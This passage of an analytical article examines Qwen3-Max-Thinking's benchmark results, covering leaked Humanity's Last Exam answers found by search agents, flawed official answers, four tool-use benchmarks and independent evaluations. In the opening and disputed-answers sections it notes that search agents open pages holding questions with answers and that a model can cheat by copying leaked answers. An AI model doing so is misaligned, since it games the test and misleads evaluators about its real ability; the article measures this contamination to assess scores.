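The researchers estimate that leaked answers inflated the score on these HLE questions by up to 4 percent. This appears to be the difference between the overall score of 24.8 percent and the 20.8 percent on questions where the search results contained no benchmark-related web address. That comparison assumes that the two groups of questions are equally hard. A more direct estimate is 2.0 points, because the agent would have had 34 correct answers instead of 37 without the three leaked ones. The true figure could be somewhat higher,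 because the detection method missed about one in six leaks when it was checked on another test.

Agents find answers to older exams online far more often. The same agent found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of its questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance questions. For 60 of 100 questions from another medical exam, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer.

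Leaks of this size are too small to explain most of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's 19.6-point gain, but they could explain much of its 4.0-point lead if Alibaba allowed pages that the other companies blocked.

### Disputed answers

Some of HLE's official answers are also wrong. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions against published research and estimated that 29 percent of the answers (± 3.7 points) conflicted with it. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

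HLE's organisers found a lower but still substantial rate in a health-focused subset, where expert reviewers disagreed with the official answer on 18 percent of questions, or 25 percent when counting every question on which at least one expert disagreed.

The organisers' selection method makes such errors more common. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer. If models solve 80 percent of the 950 sound questions, the organisers reject those and keep 190. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions survive, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The error rate rises from 5 percent among the submissions to about 21 percent in the exam.

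Biology, medicine and chemistry make up about 18 percent of HLE. If FutureHouse's estimate holds for all of those questions, faulty answers in these subjects affect about 5 percent of the exam. Errors in mathematics and other subjects would add to that.

*HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the exam, sorts the defects by where they occur. A question may lack the information needed to solve it, an official answer may contradict established facts, and a worked solution may leave out an assumption it needs. Qwen's notes for Qwen3.5 refer to this version, so Qwen's later scores are not directly comparable with those from January.

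Wrong official answers lower scores on HLE with tools, because a model that searches the literature and reports the correct finding loses the point. Leaks raise scores, because a model can cheat by finding the official answer and copying it.

HLE scores have continued to rise since January. In *LiveBrowseComp*'s tests in the spring, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 solved 50.2 percent of HLE questions without tools and 58.2 percent with them. It had four attempts at each question, a more lenient test than the one behind Alibaba's 49.8 percent. By December 2026, all five models in Alibaba's table had newer replacements, so its ranking describes the field as of January.

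### The four tool-use tests

Alibaba's "Tool Use" category contains four other benchmarks:

| Test | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | GPT-5.2-Thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau² Bench | 82.1 | 80.9 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 80.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | 67.7 | 63.1 | 77.5 | 72.5 | 61.2 |
| Vita Bench | 40.9 | 38.2 | 56.3 | 51.6 | 44.1 |
| Deep Planning | 28.7 | 44.6 | 33.9 | 23.3 | 21.6 |

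Qwen3-Max-Thinking comes third on three of the four tool-use benchmarks and fourth on the other, Vita Bench. Each benchmark supplies the functions that the model calls, as a developer would. None of them tests Alibaba's own search, memory or code interpreter.

Tau² Bench has the model act as a customer service agent handling tasks such as changing an airline passenger's booking. The model has to talk to a simulated customer, call the right functions and follow the company's rules.

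BFCL-V4, the fourth version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model picks the right function and fills in its inputs correctly. It comes closest to testing adaptive tool use because it includes search and memory tasks, as well as requests that none of the available functions can handle, where the model should make no call. Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 67.7 overall, but this score doesn't show how well it did on those requests.

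Vita Bench simulates everyday services. *VitaBench* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes 400 tasks with 66 tools, covering food delivery, purchases in shops and restaurants, and travel. The simulated user may be vague or change their mind, so the model also has to ask questions. *MAD-OPD* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, states that 100 of the tasks combine several services. The best models solved only about 30 percent of these combined tasks in 2025. Alibaba's table doesn't indicate whether its score of 40.9 covers the combined tasks, the easier ones or both.

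Deep Planning, created by Alibaba's Qwen team, is the best documented of the four. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on planning multi-day trips and filling shopping baskets within a budget. The models use 9 functions for travel and 15 for shopping, with a limit of 400 calls per task. The functions read from an offline database, so the results don't depend on the quality of a search engine, and models can't find the answers online.

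The score of 28.7 is the average of 13.8 percent for travel and 43.5 percent for shopping. A plan counts only if every detail is right. Qwen3-Max-Thinking met all of the user's personal requirements in 61.7 percent of its travel plans, but a plan still failed if it had a single timetable clash or wrong total. With thinking turned off, the average fell to 12.8 percent, so reasoning between tool calls more than doubled the score.

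The Qwen team also found that even the best models sometimes skipped necessary tool calls in long tasks, for instance by failing to check how to travel between two places in a city. These failures directly indicate poor judgment about when to use a tool, and they can't be detected from HLE scores.

Python is well suited to adding up a trip's costs, but Alibaba's API did not allow the code interpreter in the same request as a developer's functions. These four scores may therefore overstate or understate how well the model does in Qwen Chat, where it can combine the built-in tools.

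### Independent results

Artificial Analysis tested the model three days after its release and gave it an HLE score of 26 percent, compared with 22 percent for DeepSeek V3.2. Both scores are a few points below those Alibaba reported for the models without tools, but the gap between the models is similar.

The closest independent test of tool use is GDPval-AA, in which models carry out office tasks such as preparing a presentation. They can browse the web and run commands on a computer, using software from Artificial Analysis instead of Alibaba's built-in tools. The results are Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. Under the standard formula, the chance that model A's work beats model B's is

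1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings.

| Model | GDPval-AA rating | Expected win rate of Qwen3-Max-Thinking against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1316 | 30% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1192 | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1186 | 48% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1074 | 63% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking preview | 958 | 77% |

The January model clearly improved on its preview but was roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, although it beat that model by 9 points on HLE with tools in Alibaba's table. A strong result on exam questions with search doesn't guarantee similar performance on practical work.

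Vals AI's *Qwen 3 Max Thinking* (2026) reports similarly mixed results from early February. The model came second on CorpFin, a test on corporate finance documents, and did 10 percent better than the earlier Qwen3-Max on a test of financial research by agents. It did worse than its predecessor on two agentic coding tests, placing 20th on SWE-bench Verified and 25th on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Vals AI also found that the model could become expensive in long tasks with many tool calls, partly because it used cached text less than its predecessor did. Alibaba's pricing adds to the cost, since it charges two and a half times the basic rate per token once a request exceeds 128,000 tokens.

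In January, the model scored 40 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests. The preview had scored 32, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 scored 42, and Kimi K2.5 scored 47. A later page, Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de Qwen3 Max Thinking*, gives the same model an estimated 21. The estimate is lower because Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests behind the index, adding areas such as legal work and spreadsheet analysis, so the two scores are on different scales. On the revised index, 21 was above the median of 12 for models in the same price range.
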